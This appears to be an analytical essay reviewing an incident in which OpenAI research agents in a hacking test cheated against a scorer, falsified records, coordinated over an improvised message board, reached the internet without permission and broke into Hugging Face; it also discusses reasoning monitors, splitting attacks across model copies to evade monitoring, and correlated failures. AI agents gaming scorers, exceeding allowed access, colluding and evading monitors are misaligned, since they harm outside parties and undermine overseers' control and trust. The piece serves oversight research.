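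The agents' written reasoning was especially useful. Unlike the General Motors staff who avoided taking notes, the agents wrote openly about cheating, and even those that wanted to falsify records of their actions showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. This openness may not last. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour keeps earning high scores while another model watches for it, agents will be under pressure to misbehave less visibly.

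Even with these records, OpenAI and the investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators classified about 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, but they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

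Diffused deception like that at the heater company would be harder to find in such records, because no single context contains anything suspicious. The attackers in this incident wrote about what they were doing, so the investigators could find cheating by searching one agent's context at a time, as they did in most of their searches.

Anderson discusses a deliberate version of this problem. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Splitting up the campaign kept Anthropic's monitoring from recognising it. Anderson also cites Makins and colleagues, who show that monitoring agents one at a time fails against such attacks.

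The investigators also matched important messages with the agents that had written and read them, a technique that would work better for detecting diffused deception. At the heater company, it would show that the test report had never reached the agent that wrote the safety page. But someone would first have to suspect the page, or a program would have to check every safety claim this way before publication.

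### Warnings that people did not connect

The investigators read these records after the attack, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before it. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and gaining internet access that they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a similar board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity made the package store unavailable, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on them.

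Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. If a spokesperson had said on 17 July that OpenAI had nothing to do with the attack, the company would have misled the public without anyone lying, even though its own transcripts contained proof that the statement was false. This would have been diffused deception by a human organisation, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI made such a statement.

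OpenAI now uses AI to monitor agents' reasoning while they work. It claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents were so explicit, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

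### How far the case applies elsewhere

The conditions of the test made misconduct more likely. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking and given the agents lighter instructions than its products use. Its preliminary tests suggest that the instructions and software from its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. An ordinary company would usually have such safeguards, but its agents could still face impossible tasks, such as summarising a file that does not exist.

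Training may explain the agents' loyalty better than their lack of a career does. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that the model had occasionally used improvised channels to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training in collaboration might explain why they followed one another's requests. If so, the agents helped each other because of their training, and having no job to lose only removed a reason to refuse. Anderson reports similar but apparently less serious behaviour in copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which coordinated across separate test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, though he thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training.

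Anderson argues more broadly that a model can go wrong in some situations and not others, and that when one copy does, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. The behaviour might spread through messages between agents, or something in their shared workspace might affect all of them at once. People who worry about dangerous AI often imagine a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. Tests showing that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule out these correlated failures, however they arise.

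An AI organisation could start misleading the public in the second way without its agents contacting each other. If the heater company added a line to its shared style guide telling writers to leave unresolved test results out of public pages, every AI copy that writes safety pages might begin omitting them on the same day. Human writers might follow the guide too, but they differ more from one another, so one of them is more likely to ask what "unresolved" covers.

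Anderson argues convincingly that such failures can happen, but the incident does not show how strongly failures are correlated across copies of a model. Most of the agents on the board had already tried to cheat, and DeepMind's hundred copies of one model responded to the same false proofs in several different ways. Anderson also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that tested whether bad ideas spread from agent to agent and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce.
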